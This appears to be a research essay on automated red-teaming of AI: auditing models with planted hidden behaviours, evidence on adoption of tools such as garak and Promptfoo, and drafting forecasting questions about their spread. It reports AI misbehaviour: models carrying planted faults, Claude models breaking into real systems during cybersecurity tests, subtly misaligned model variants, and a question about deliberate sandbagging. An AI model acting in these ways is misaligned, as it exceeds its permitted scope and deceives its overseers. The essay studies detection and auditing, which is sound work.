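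AuditBench was still in use in November 2026, when *WaXup* (2026) used its smaller Qwen models to test an improved way to train such add-ons. That month, *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) showed that retraining a limited number of a model's parameters on a small, fixed dataset can bring out a planted behaviour without knowledge of its trigger. Nobody has yet compared this method with other auditing tools.

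### Do planted faults resemble natural ones?

Planted faults may be too easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that narrow training changes a small and readable part of a model, whereas a natural fault may be more diffuse. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the planting method affects detection. They used seven training methods to give small models harmless habits, such as a preference for Italian food, and adjusted the training so that each habit showed up about equally often. Activation oracles identified the habit 41.1% of the time on average. The rate fell to 16.3% for models that had learned the habit by imitating another model, and to 10.8% when the habit was added during a normal stage of training, which is closer to how a natural fault would arise.

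Planting a fault can also damage the model, which can make the fault harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, retrained 80 models from an earlier study with a gentler method. Where retraining restored more of a model's general ability, the logit lens, a tool for reading a model's internals, also tended to get better at recovering the planted rule. They list AuditBench among the projects that did not check for such damage, but the revised AuditBench paper includes a check. Three of the retrained models kept 95.4% of the original's ability to follow instructions, though they sometimes invented facts or wandered off topic. Because planting can make a fault either easier or harder to find, there is no simple way to convert an AuditBench score into a detection rate for natural faults.

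Another Anthropic exercise used faults closer to natural ones. In its February 2026 report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic describes four Claude Sonnet 4 variants that became subtly misaligned in realistic versions of its own training process. Its automated audit rated all four worse than the comparison models. But Anthropic concedes that it has not fully repeated its exercises with planted faults on its most capable models, which are the most likely to evade detection. METR (2026), an independent evaluator that reviewed the report, pointed to some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed and suspected there was more.

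In September 2026 Anthropic analysed four more serious incidents, in which Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests, and wrote that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us" of misalignment this severe. Earlier audits had picked up milder forms of the same recklessness, but they had not included an exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within its permitted scope. A test with planted faults would have revealed that gap only if whoever planted the fault had already thought of such a situation.

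## How widely the frameworks are used

Nobody knows what share of organisations routinely use an automated red-teaming framework. Several leading AI developers have described their own use in convincing detail, but for everyone else there are only indirect indicators, which are easy to misread. Suppose a programmer at the online shop stars garak on GitHub and installs it, and the shop's head of security tells a survey that the company tests its AI. The shop has then raised three indicators of use, even if nobody there ever runs a scan.

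### Stars on GitHub

GitHub users star a project to bookmark it, show approval or support its developers, and can do so without installing it. Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026) gives the star counts for ten open-source tools on 9 November 2026.

| Tool | Main use | Stars | Last change to the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promptfoo | testing applications during development | 26,998 | 9 Nov 2026 |
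| garak | scanning models for known weaknesses | 9,967 | 6 Nov 2026 |
| AI-Infra-Guard (Tencent) | attacking agents and scanning the software around them | 7,447 | 5 Nov 2026 |
| Giskard | general testing library | 5,947 | 9 Nov 2026 |
| PyRIT | scripted attacks by a security team | 4,777 | 9 Nov 2026 |
| Inspect | general evaluations, including Petri's audits | 3,209 | 9 Nov 2026 |
| DeepTeam | red-teaming models and agents from Python | 3,093 | 23 Oct 2026 |
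| FuzzyAI | mutating prompts to find jailbreaks | 1,603 | 6 Feb 2026 |
| promptmap | scanning one application for prompt injection | 1,294 | 1 Dec 2025 |
| AgentDojo | research benchmark for prompt injection | 1,008 | 2 Jun 2026 |

Other records are consistent with the two largest counts. Trendshift's *promptfoo/promptfoo* shows 26,800 stars on 5 November and gains of about 40 a day, which would bring the total to almost 27,000 four days later. Trendshift's *NVIDIA/garak* shows about 10,000 stars on 16 November, and HelloGitHub, a directory of open-source projects, shows 10,302 in early December. The counts for AI-Infra-Guard, PyRIT and DeepTeam come only from Agent Security Index.

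The star counts are accurate but are a poor measure of how much a tool is used. Stars don't expire when people stop using a tool. promptmap still had 1,294 stars although nobody had changed its code for 11 months. News also affects star counts. According to Star History's *promptfoo/promptfoo*, Promptfoo topped GitHub's daily list of trending projects in its programming language on 10 March 2026, the day after OpenAI announced that it would buy the company.

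Most users never star a tool. Snyk's *promptfoo vulnerabilities*, a security company's page about the package, showed 18,176 stars in spring 2026, when Promptfoo's founders counted 130,000 active developers a month, so at least 86% of those developers had not starred it. A star from a student also counts as much as one from a government. Inspect has about an eighth of Promptfoo's stars, yet the UK AI Security Institute uses it to test leading models before release.

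People can also buy stars, usually in batches of 50 or 100, although GitHub forbids this. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) searched GitHub's records for accounts that starred a single project and then did almost nothing else, and for groups of at least 50 accounts that starred the same ten or more projects in bursts. It found six million suspected fake stars from July 2019 to December 2024.

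That is under 2% of all stars in the period, but in July 2024 about one in six of the projects that gained 50 or more stars seemed to have a fake-star campaign behind it. Most of the projects with campaigns were probably malware posing as pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots, and GitHub has since deleted 90% of them. In a sample of the surviving projects, AI projects were the largest group after spam and phishing.

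He and colleagues name almost none of the projects, so their study doesn't show whether the tools in the table have fake stars. It flags a project only if more than a tenth of its stars look fake, so it would also miss a modest campaign by a popular tool. Promptfoo could have bought 2,000 stars without being flagged. But its recent record looks ordinary. In the two months to 5 November it never gained more than 62 stars in a day, and it gained fewer at weekends, as one would expect if the stars came from working developers.

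Bought stars don't seem to bring in users. In *Social Proof is in the Pudding*, Shen and Sood (2026) picked 100 of 622 new Python packages at random and asked acquaintances to star them. They also bought 50 stars for each of 25 of these packages. Three months later, they detected no effect on downloads or on contributions to the projects. The experiment shows that a star count can rise without a detectable change in use. The packages were obscure and received few extra stars, so the results don't show what several thousand more would do for a well-known tool.

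### Package downloads

Downloads are slightly better evidence, because they show that the software was at least fetched, but they are often automated, and the figure depends heavily on who calculates it. On npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, Promptfoo had 228,000 weekly downloads in late April 2026, according to the security company Socket. Snyk's page listed 66,454 a few weeks earlier. Snyk averages over the previous 12 months and leaves out weekends, so its figure lags when downloads are rising.

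At Socket's rate, Promptfoo would have had almost a million downloads a month, or seven to eight for each of the 130,000 developers its founders called active. Some of those developers will have installed several updates, but automated builds probably account for much of the total. If a team makes 50 changes a day and its server downloads a fresh copy for each one, it generates 250 downloads in a working week. About 900 such teams would generate all 228,000 weekly downloads.

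Automated traffic can make download counts greatly overstate a tool's popularity. Amplifying's *npm downloads*, which tracks coding agents, reports that OpenAI's Codex was getting about a million downloads a day in spring 2026. From 30 April to 6 May, it got between 13 and 46 million a day, and then the figure immediately fell back. Amplifying attributes the burst to automated traffic around a new release.

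Downloads can also understate use. After Anthropic began recommending other ways to install Claude Code in late April 2026, the tool's weekly npm downloads fell from about 13 million to 8 million, with no sign that people had stopped using it. Npm downloads also undercount Promptfoo's use, on a smaller scale, because users can install it through Homebrew, a software installer popular on Macs, or Python's pip.

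garak, PyRIT and DeepTeam are Python tools, so the place to look for their downloads is PyPI, the Python registry, and one can't simply set its totals beside Promptfoo's. Some organisations keep a complete copy of PyPI, known as a mirror, which automatically fetches each new release of every package. PyPI Stats warns that downloads therefore jump on the day of a release, and it filters out the mirrors it knows about in some of its breakdowns. Python Packaging User Guide's *Analyzing PyPI package downloads* shows how to count only downloads made with pip, which gives a different total again. A fair comparison of the five leading tools would have to use the same weeks, leave out mirrors and automated builds, and add up every way of installing each tool. It would still count copies, not organisations.

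Faking downloads takes little skill. *How Reliable Are FOSS Popularity Metrics?* (2025) points to a ready-made program for inflating npm counts. In a second experiment, Shen and Sood used a script to raise the median download count of some Python packages from about 20 to 100, and again found no effect on later downloads.

### Surveys of organisations

Surveys at least count organisations, but most come from companies that sell security products, and their questions rarely cover how widely the frameworks are used. THE Journal's *Education's AI Safety Blind Spot* reported an alarming figure about schools and universities from a survey by Kiteworks, a data-security company. Pentera (2026), which sells security testing, commissioned a survey of large American organisations. Google paid for the Cloud Security Alliance's *The State of AI Security and Governance* (2025). *Organization Matters*,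 the interview study by researchers at Syracuse University, comes closest to a survey without a seller behind it.

| Study | Who answered | Commissioned or run by | Relevant result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kiteworks | 225 security, IT and risk leaders in ten industries and eight regions | Kiteworks | 6% of education organisations had red-teamed their AI |
| Pentera | 300 senior security executives at US organisations with at least 3,000 employees | Pentera | 52% direct penetration testers at their AI systems |
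| Cloud Security Alliance | organisations worldwide | Google | security teams use AI for red-teaming |
| *Organization Matters* | 17 people in or close to red-teaming in China | Syracuse University | 11 of 15 red-teamers did not rely on automated tools |

The 6% probably represents one or two organisations. THE Journal does not report how many of the 225 leaders worked in education, but an even split across ten industries would give 22 or 23. One in 17 and two in 33 both round to 6%. If it was one in 17, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.1% to 29%. The article's headline also changes the meaning by stating that only 6% of "student-facing systems" are tested. Kiteworks asked about organisations, and an organisation that has red-teamed one system may not have tested its others.

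Pentera's sample of 300 executives is larger and better defined, but its results depend heavily on how the question was worded. When asked where they direct penetration testers, who are paid to break into a company's systems, 52% of the executives included AI. When asked which AI-related threats their red-teaming covers, only 4% said they had not added any, which could be reported as 96% coverage. Both answers can be true because the options for the second question included phishing messages written by AI and employees' use of unapproved AI tools. A company can test whether its staff fall for a fake email without testing any AI system of its own.

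Even the 52% is hard to interpret. Two thirds of the executives had limited or no knowledge of which AI systems their organisations were using, and they are unlikely to have tested the ones they didn't know about. Only 11% had dedicated tools for protecting AI systems, while 75% relied on general security tools. That suggests much of the testing was ordinary penetration testing that happened to include an AI system. The use of frameworks could still be higher than 11%, since an executive might not think of a free testing toolkit as a tool for protecting AI.

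The Cloud Security Alliance's result is about security teams that use AI for red-teaming, which is different from testing AI systems. Such a team may use a language model extensively to attack the company's ordinary network without ever testing the company's chatbot.

A sponsor's interest can push survey figures up or down. A seller can use a low figure to argue that customers have a dangerous gap they should pay to close, or a high one to argue that competitors are already paying. It is therefore safer to look at who answered and exactly what they were asked than to try to correct for the sponsor.

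*Organization Matters* doesn't promote a product, but it wasn't designed to estimate how common automated tools are. Its participants were recruited through social networks and then through the contacts of those recruits. Of the 15 red-teamers in the main study, five were university researchers, six worked inside technology companies, two worked at outside testing firms and two worked on government projects. They mostly complained that the tools didn't fit their practical needs. Such a sample can explain why people avoid a tool, but it can't show what share of companies use one, in China or elsewhere. None of the four studies gives a figure for how many organisations use an automated framework, as distinct from testing by hand.

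Researchers can also measure use by reading code instead of asking people. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (2026) examines the code of 157 open-source AI agents, from coding assistants to browser automation. The same method would suit red-teaming frameworks, since a Promptfoo configuration file is often stored with the code it tests. It would miss companies that keep their code private and teams that run scans without leaving any trace in the project. The study also included only agents with at least 100 GitHub stars, so its sample depends on stars, the weakest indicator of use.

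### Documented use

A published account of what an organisation tested, and with which tool, is stronger evidence than any of these figures. Many accounts are much less detailed. NVIDIA says on its garak website that many companies have built successful products on the tool, but doesn't name them. Promptfoo's GitHub page names OpenAI and Anthropic as users but doesn't say what they use it for, and one of the two now owns it. Promptfoo also says it "powers LLM apps serving 10M+ users in production". That figure counts the users of applications that developers tested with Promptfoo, and a single popular application could account for all ten million.

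Microsoft, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have given the best accounts of their automated red-teaming, including what they tested and what they found. Most of these companies clearly use it routinely, so it is already normal practice among developers of leading models.

One can't extrapolate from AI developers to companies such as online shops, because AI developers have specialists, large budgets and models that hundreds of millions of people use. They also have a reason to publish long safety reports, which reassure customers and governments. A retailer that scans its assistant every night gains little by saying so, and would tell attackers which tests the assistant has already passed.

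Published accounts can also appear late. OpenAI was using precursors of GPT-Red months before it announced the model. A count of documented users is therefore a minimum that may be some months out of date. The minimum is still reliable, because a company that names a tool, a target and a result is unlikely to have made up the account.

### Company purchases

Larger companies have been buying the makers of these tools. Agent Security Index dates three deals besides OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo:

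- The security company Zscaler announced on 3 November 2025 that it was buying SPLX, which tests AI assistants and agents.
- Anaconda, which distributes Python software, announced on 4 August 2026 that it was buying Enkrypt AI, whose products attack agents and also protect them.
- CrowdStrike, another security company, signed an agreement to buy Dreadnode on 3 November 2026. The sale had not closed six days later.

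Those three sellers are half of the six commercial platforms on Agent Security Index's list. The buyers evidently expect their customers to want AI testing, and they know their customers better than most survey companies do. But a purchase reflects expected demand rather than current use. A buyer may also want the staff or technology more than the existing business, and a small company may sell because it has struggled to find customers on its own.

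Acquisitions of red-teaming companies will probably make use harder to measure. Once Zscaler or CrowdStrike includes a red-teaming tool in a larger package, everyone who buys the package has the tool, even if they never use it. The company could then truthfully claim thousands of customers for a tool that a few dozen of them use.

Price doesn't seem to be holding organisations back. The leading toolkits are free, although the models that run the tests cost money. Of the six commercial platforms, only Enkrypt AI publishes its prices, and the more expensive of its two listed paid plans costs $1,499 a month, or about $18,000 a year. The large organisations in Pentera's survey spent an average of about $300,000 a year on penetration testing. Only 17% of their executives named budget as one of the main obstacles to securing AI, while 50% named a lack of expertise. A planning agent like Dreadnode's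 might help organisations that lack expertise, and that may be part of what CrowdStrike is paying for.

### Use required before release

A rule that stops a release until a framework has run is the strongest sign of adoption, because staff can't quietly skip the test. Some companies have set such rules for themselves. Promptfoo's founders say these include some of the companies that run it in their automated builds. Governments and standards bodies increasingly ask for adversarial testing, but they have not required automated red-teaming or a particular tool.

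*AVISE* (2026), a paper about another testing framework, cites two official requirements for red-teaming, the European Union's AI Act and a US presidential order. The order appears to be President Biden's from 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The AI Act, which is still law, requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to conduct and document adversarial testing, and to evaluate their models with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. That wording favours software over improvised manual testing, but it doesn't name any software.

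Developers can sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the EU's rules. The code treats red-teaming as one of several ways to evaluate a model and lets developers choose their tools. The evaluation duties fall on the few companies that develop the most capable models, not on an online shop that builds an assistant on one of them, so the rules mostly apply to companies that were already red-teaming.

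The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The reported terms don't mention automated red-teaming or any tool, and an auditor could satisfy them by checking procedures without attacking a model. If the auditors do run attacks, choosing software may be awkward because some of the tools come from companies under audit. Nvidia maintains garak, OpenAI owns Promptfoo and Anthropic created Petri.

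OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), published on 20 October, is voluntary guidance. It divides a test into eight phases, from planning and reconnaissance through exploitation to reporting and repair. OWASP's summary of the manual emphasises reproducible findings but doesn't call for automation or mention a tool.

NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, gives more detail about the draft that OWASP opened for comment in July. The draft recommended measures such as attack success rate and the judge's false-positive rate. It also included an instruction for testers to turn successful attacks into tests that run automatically whenever developers change the software. This is the closest any of these documents comes to recommending automation, and it applies to repeating known attacks, not finding new ones. NeuralTrust has an interest in the manual's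 success because one of its jailbreak methods appears in the appendix. The final version may differ from the draft.

A guide from another OWASP project, the AI Exchange, lists and rates tools including PyRIT, garak and Promptfoo. But *AI security testing*, a newer version of the project's guidance, calls for "manual or automated tests", so a team can follow it without using any of these tools.

Insurers may have more influence over ordinary companies than any of these documents. In Pentera's survey, 44% of executives said their cyber insurer required proof of penetration testing of their AI systems, 52% said theirs did not, and the rest were unsure. Pentera's report also mistakenly presents the figure as 44% of insurance providers, but the survey asked customers, many of whom may share an insurer. The executives may also have been thinking of general testing requirements. Still, an insurer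 can refuse to cover a company that has no proof of testing, and a scan with a free toolkit would be a cheap way to produce some.

A company that scans its assistant only to satisfy an insurer has little reason to look hard for faults. *Organization Matters* describes how red-teaming can fail even when red-teamers do their job. One participant worked for an outside firm and attacked a client's system by getting it to invent reports of weather disasters. Managers first thought the results might make good publicity, but later they became furious and ordered the attacks to stop. "They want the blue team to win," he explained, meaning the defenders. A count of organisations that red-team their AI would still include that client.

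## Writing a forecasting question about their spread

Two people could look at the same evidence in January 2028 and reasonably disagree about whether the forecast "Automated red-teaming will be widespread by the end of 2027" came true, because it doesn't specify who has to use the tools, how many of them must do so and how often. Suppose that by then every leading AI developer attacks its models with software before each release, while the online shop and most companies like it have never run a scan. One person could call the practice widespread because nearly all the models people use have gone through it, while the other could say it isn't because most organisations using AI don't do it.

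Forecasters deal with this problem by writing resolution criteria, the rules for settling a question. Metaculus' *FAQ*, from a website where thousands of people make forecasts and receive scores, compares these rules to a legal contract. Two people who read them carefully should expect the same verdict from the same events. A question about the frameworks has to fix six things:

- the tool, either by name or by a definition that separates a framework from a benchmark
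- the user, and whether one team's use counts as the whole company's
- the threshold, as a number
- the date, with a time zone (Metaculus prefers "before 1 January 2028" to "by the end of 2027")
- the source that settles the question, and how to read it
- what happens if the source has no data

Metaculus has had trouble with the last two. One question asked for the Google Trends index of Substack, a newsletter service, at the end of 2022. The index depends on the date range a user selects, and the question didn't specify one. Another question, about the average price of a ransomware kit, relied on a Microsoft report that no longer included the figure when the question was due to be resolved. Metaculus looked for an equivalent source and found none.

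In such cases Metaculus can mark the question Ambiguous, if nobody can establish what happened, or Annulled, if the facts are clear but the question doesn't fit them. Forecasters get no score either way.

### OpenAI's "High" risk score

A question about OpenAI's risk ratings shows how a source can change while a forecasting question is open. Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st …* (2024) asked whether OpenAI would report a "pre-mitigation score of High or higher" for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risk by the end of 2025. It came from a survey on AI progress and opened on 4 December 2024. An early copy of the page shows nine forecasters and a 40% chance of Yes.

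The wording followed OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, the company's first rules for handling dangerous capabilities, which scored models before and after safety measures. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced it on 15 April 2025. In the new version, OpenAI tracks biological and chemical risks together, moves nuclear and radiological risks to a list for further research, and drops the levels "low" and "medium". It also narrows the definition of "High". A model could previously qualify by helping an expert develop a new kind of threat, but now it has to help novices create known biological or chemical threats.

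In May, the survey's organisers announced in *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) that the CBRN question would resolve as ambiguous because OpenAI now tracked the risk differently. Two months later, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, its first product rated High for biological risk (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI called the rating a precaution and said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model met the threshold (*ChatGPT Agent System Card*, 2025).

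The question could arguably resolve in any of three ways. Resolving it Yes would fit its purpose, since OpenAI had put a product in its High category for the kind of risk that worried people most. Its wording supports No, since OpenAI never gave any model a High score for CBRN as a whole. Annulment would fit Metaculus's rules for questions whose assumptions have failed.

The organisers eventually resolved the question as Yes, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, which they helped write. The survey's median forecast had been 30%. Epoch AI points to a later model, GPT-5.2, which seems to have met the part of the old definition about helping non-experts. A companion question on persuasion, a risk that OpenAI had removed from its framework, ended without an answer.

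It is unclear whether Metaculus reached the same verdict. An undated copy of its CBRN question page shows a 10% chance and no resolution. Metaculus lists the companion question on cybersecurity as resolved Yes, which was easy to determine because OpenAI had reported the necessary score before it changed the framework.

Resolving the question as Yes was reasonable, but unfair to anyone who had believed the organisers in May and stopped following it. A rule for revisions could have prevented this, such as: "If OpenAI changes its categories, use the one that covers biological weapons, and count a model that OpenAI treats as High as a precaution." A later question, Metaculus' *When will OpenAI first report that an AI system has achieved the …* (2025), uses the new biological and chemical category, but its title still leaves unclear whether treating a model as High as a precaution counts.

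### Promptfoo's stars

A public count for one named tool makes the simplest question about the frameworks:

> **Will Promptfoo have at least 45,000 stars on GitHub at 12:00 UTC on 31 December 2027?** The question refers to the repository located at promptfoo/promptfoo on 5 December 2026. The exact count from GitHub's API determines the answer, with no correction for suspected fake stars. If the owner renames or moves the repository, the count at the new address applies. Stars on copies or successor projects do not count. If the owner deletes the repository or makes it private, the answer is No. If GitHub provides no count at the deadline, the first count it provides within seven days applies. If it provides none in that time, the administrator annuls the question.

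If Promptfoo keeps gaining about 40 stars a day, it will have about 43,700 at the deadline, so a threshold of 45,000 leaves both answers plausible. Metaculus also lets forecasters predict the number itself, which would remove the need for a threshold.

The rule doesn't correct for fake stars because any correction would depend on somebody's judgement of which stars were fake. As a result, someone who wanted the question to resolve Yes could buy the last few hundred stars. Metaculus rejects questions that encourage illegal or harmful acts, so it might prefer a count that is harder to buy.

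### Frameworks named in safety reports

Safety reports are better evidence of use than stars, but a question about them needs more definitions:

> Between 1 January and 31 December 2027 (UTC), will at least four of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX name an open-source red-teaming framework in the safety report of a flagship model? A flagship is a model that the company's announcement describes as its most capable overall. A safety report is a system card, model card or similar document that the company publishes about that model. The report must appear within the period and state that the company, or someone working for it, used the framework to attack or audit the model. A framework is software that generates or selects tests, runs them against a model and scores the results. garak, PyRIT, Promptfoo and Petri qualify, even if renamed, as long as their licences let anyone use, change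 and share the code. A benchmark or a general evaluation library does not qualify. A private version counts only if the report names the open-source framework it is based on. Each company includes its subsidiaries and successors. If two of the five merge, they count as one and the threshold stays at four. A company that publishes no such report counts as not naming a framework.

The ChatGPT agent report shows why the definitions matter. It describes red-teaming by people and a test with StrongREJECT, an open benchmark. In that test, OpenAI inserted known jailbreaks into harmful requests and had software grade the answers, much as garak does. Without the sentence about benchmarks, readers would disagree about whether to count the report. They might also disagree about whether ChatGPT agent was a flagship, since OpenAI introduced it as an agentic model in the same family as o3.

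Anthropic would probably qualify already, because its system cards include results from the public version of Petri. Whoever posts the question should read the latest reports from the other four companies and state how many of the five qualify when the question opens, so that forecasters know how many more a Yes requires.

Sources disagree about the starting point for one question in the survey on AI progress. Binksmith and colleagues give the CBRN score of OpenAI's o1-preview model as Low, while Epoch AI gives the level at the time as Medium. Medium is probably right, because the question was meant to ask about the next level up, and it asked about High.

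### Software against human testers

A company deciding whether to hire testers would learn most from a fair contest:

> Will the first fair comparison published between 1 January and 31 December 2027 (UTC) show that an automated red-teaming framework breaks an AI system in more scenarios than human testers do? The answer is Yes if the framework breaks at least ten percentage points more of the scenarios and the 95% confidence interval for the difference excludes zero. Otherwise the answer is No, including if nobody publishes a fair comparison in that period. In a fair comparison, both sides attack the same version of the same system, with the same safeguards, in the same 50 or more scenarios, which neither side has seen before. Both get the same information, number of days and budget for wages and computing, and any limit on attempts applies to both. At least ten human testers take part,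 each with a year of paid red-teaming or a prize from a public contest. They may use any software that does not choose or send attacks by itself. Nobody helps the framework after the start. The judges are people who do not know which side made each attack. The framework may be private, but the organisation that runs the comparison must not own or sell it.

"Equal conditions" could mean equal time, an equal number of messages or an equal budget. With equal time and no limit on cost, a framework could win by sending a million messages. Limiting it to the same number of messages as a person would remove its main advantage, which is that it can keep trying. An equal budget is closest to the choice a company faces. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster, uses a similar rule in her predictions on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Where the computing budget is unclear, she imagines the AI spending about what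 a person would charge for the same task.

Binksmith and colleagues set different conditions for different benchmarks. On a test of machine-learning research, an AI system could make many attempts as long as it cost no more than the human experts. On a test of repairing software, they allowed only one attempt, so they rejected the 71.7% that OpenAI's o3 had scored using the best of five attempts.

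OpenAI's comparison of GPT-Red with human red-teamers would fail the draft's conditions even if it appeared in 2027, if only because OpenAI owns GPT-Red.

A drawback of defaulting to No is that a No could mean either that people won or that nobody ran the experiment. But without a default, the question might have no way to resolve No. Metaculus had to annul a question about whether any prediction market would cause its users to lose at least $1 million, because showing that this had never happened would have taken an absurd amount of research. It annuls such questions even when the answer is clearly Yes, because otherwise forecasters would learn that these questions only count when the answer is Yes and would raise their forecasts.

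Metaculus's conditional questions can separate the two outcomes. The first question is whether anyone will publish a fair comparison, and the second is whether the framework will win if someone does. If nobody publishes one, Metaculus annuls the second question.

### Awkward cases

The table shows how the three drafts handle events that could easily happen before 2028.

| Event | Promptfoo's stars | Safety reports | Software against people |
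|---|---|---|---|
| A project changes its name | the count continues at the new address | the new name counts | no effect |
| A company uses a private version | no effect | counts only if the report names the public framework | counts |
| An AI company buys the tool | no effect while the code stays public | counts while the licence stays open | the buyer cannot run the comparison |
| The source stops appearing | annulled after seven days | the company counts as not naming a framework | No |

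These rules give clear answers, but some could mislead. If Promptfoo's code moved to another account, as garak's moved to Nvidia's in 2024, the first question would not be affected. But if OpenAI launched a successor in a new repository, users might leave the old one, and the answer could be No even though use was growing.

Private versions are harder to count. Google DeepMind built its auditing framework, Gram, on Petri. A Gemini safety report would count if it described Gram as "based on Petri", but not if it mentioned only Gram. OpenAI would not count even if it attacked every model with GPT-Red for months.

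Acquisitions can also change what a source measures. The 2025 survey asked for the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, but xAI then acquired the social network X, whose revenue had little to do with AI. The organisers decided to estimate xAI's AI revenue separately, according to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, a repost of their May update. That was sensible, but it replaced a published figure with an estimate. OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo could similarly change what a question about Promptfoo's customers measures, if every company that buys OpenAI's agent platform became a Promptfoo customer.

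If a company stops publishing safety reports, the draft counts it against a Yes because it has not named a framework, even though it may be using one every day. The alternative is to annul the question, but then a question about five companies could be annulled because one stopped publishing.

### What is easy to settle and what matters

Anyone could settle the question about stars in a minute, but the answer would reveal little about use. The question about safety reports would take perhaps a day of reading to settle, and it covers five companies that mostly test their models already. The question about the contest between software and people would be the most useful of the three, but somebody would have to pay for an experiment.

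None of the draft questions measures adoption by ordinary organisations, which is what most people would mean by "widespread". A more direct question might be whether at least 20% of companies with a customer-facing AI assistant test it with automated attacks every month, but no existing survey could settle it.

Cotra had the same problem when she forecast how much the American public would worry about AI. She used the share of people who name computers and technology as the country's most important problem, because Gallup asks about this every month. She called it "a bit of an awkward metric" and would have preferred AI's median rank among the issues, but knew of no regular poll that measured it.

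Anyone who wants to ask the direct question could first arrange for the data to answer it. For example, a foundation or government agency could commit to running the same survey, with the same wording, at the end of 2026 and 2027, and to publishing the results whatever they were. Without such a survey, several easy questions are better than one. If Promptfoo's GitHub stars rose while fewer safety reports named a framework, readers would know not to treat stars as a sign of use by leading developers.

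### Can software write the questions?

There seem to be no public forecasting questions about the spread of these frameworks. The nearest ones ask what AI companies will report about their models. For example, *Will a Western frontier AI lab confirm an instance of unprompted strategic sandbagging* asks whether a developer or a recognised auditor will confirm that a model deliberately underperformed in a test. It lists the developers, defines a flagship model, gives exact dates and resolves to No by default. But it also accepts "credible private confirmation", which most forecasters could not check. Its list includes xAI, which would probably be replaced by SpaceX in a list written now, and the question has no rule for successor companies.

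Writing such questions by hand is slow, so researchers have started to automate it. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) used language models that can search the web to generate questions from 2,500 texts, mostly news articles. One agent proposed up to seven rough questions for each text, and another added resolution criteria. Other agents checked whether each question was worth asking, unambiguous and possible to settle. Of the 14,073 candidates, 1,499 remained.

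Three months later, other agents settled the questions, and an expert checked a random sample of 100. Three should have been annulled, but the agents had identified only one of those. They had also given two wrong answers. From this sample, Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 4% of their questions needed annulment, compared with about 8% on Metaculus, and that the agents settled about 95% correctly.

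The comparison with Metaculus makes the software look somewhat better than it should. The 95% confidence interval for the software's 4% rate runs from 1.1% to 8.4%, so the true rate could be as high as Metaculus's. All the automated questions also ended within about three months, while many on Metaculus run for years, so their sources have more time to change. When outside forecasters rated 149 of the automated questions, they accepted 75%, called 17% trivial or uninteresting, and rejected 8% as ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

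All three questions that needed to be annulled lacked data. A US government shutdown had stopped one source, and the other two never published the required figures. The agents were bad at noticing this problem, which Metaculus also had with the Microsoft report. Agents running on Gemini 3 Pro would not have annulled any questions, because they tended to accept search results without checking whether the criteria allowed the source. A careful human check took 13 minutes per question on average, or about 325 hours for the full set.

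*Paper-to-Forecast* (Hillebrandt, 2026) describes software that turns research papers into forecasting questions. One agent reviews each question as an expert critic would. A second looks for loopholes, extreme outcomes and sources that might fail. A third rewrites or discards the questions that did badly. The software narrowed over 300 candidates from six sources to 16, and a typical run over all six cost $15 to $30. The paper reports how many questions survived and how closely different forecasts of them agreed, but these results don't show whether the questions will resolve cleanly.

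The search for awkward cases is probably the most useful step to automate when writing a question about red-teaming frameworks. For example, an agent can point out that the draft doesn't cover private versions of Petri, but a person still has to decide whether they count.

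## Making and scoring the forecast

Of the three draft questions, the one about Promptfoo's stars has the best past data to forecast from. Agent Security Index counted 26,998 stars on 9 November 2026. To reach 45,000 by 31 December 2027, 417 days later, Promptfoo needs another 18,002, which is 43.2 a day or about 302 a week. According to Trendshift's daily figures, it gained that many in only one of the eight full weeks to 1 November. It averaged about 208 a week over the first six, then gained 309 and 281 in the last two.

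### Star counts over time

Promptfoo had 5,756 stars on 8 March 2025, according to ecosyste.ms, a public index of open-source projects. A year later it had just over 11,000, according to Signal & Seam's *OpenAI, Promptfoo, and the rise of the AI assurance layer* (2026), a commentary published the day after OpenAI announced its purchase of Promptfoo. The project gained about 15 stars a day over that year.

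Promptfoo gained stars quickly after the news. Skila, a directory of software tools, showed 16,400 around 16 March. beam's *Is promptfoo/promptfoo still actively maintained?* (2026) gives 21,316 for 22 May and a gain of 277 in the previous 30 days, which implies 21,039 on 22 April. So about a third of the stars Promptfoo had in November arrived within six weeks of the announcement.

Gains then dropped to about nine stars a day. They recovered to 34 a day between 22 May and 17 August, when Star History showed 24,300 stars, and averaged 32 a day from then until 9 November.

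There are two simple ways to extend this record. Let *S* be the November count, *S*₀ an earlier count and *d* the number of days between them. If Promptfoo keeps adding the same number of stars each day, it will finish with

*S* + (*S* − *S*₀) × 417/*d*.

If it keeps growing by the same percentage each day, it will finish with

*S* × (*S*/*S*₀)^(417/*d*).

The results depend on the earlier count one starts from.

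| Starting date | Stars then | Steady addition | Steady percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 March 2025 | 5,756 | 41,500 | 77,500 |
| 22 April 2026 | 21,039 | 39,400 | 45,300 |
| 22 May 2026 | 21,316 | 40,900 | 48,000 |
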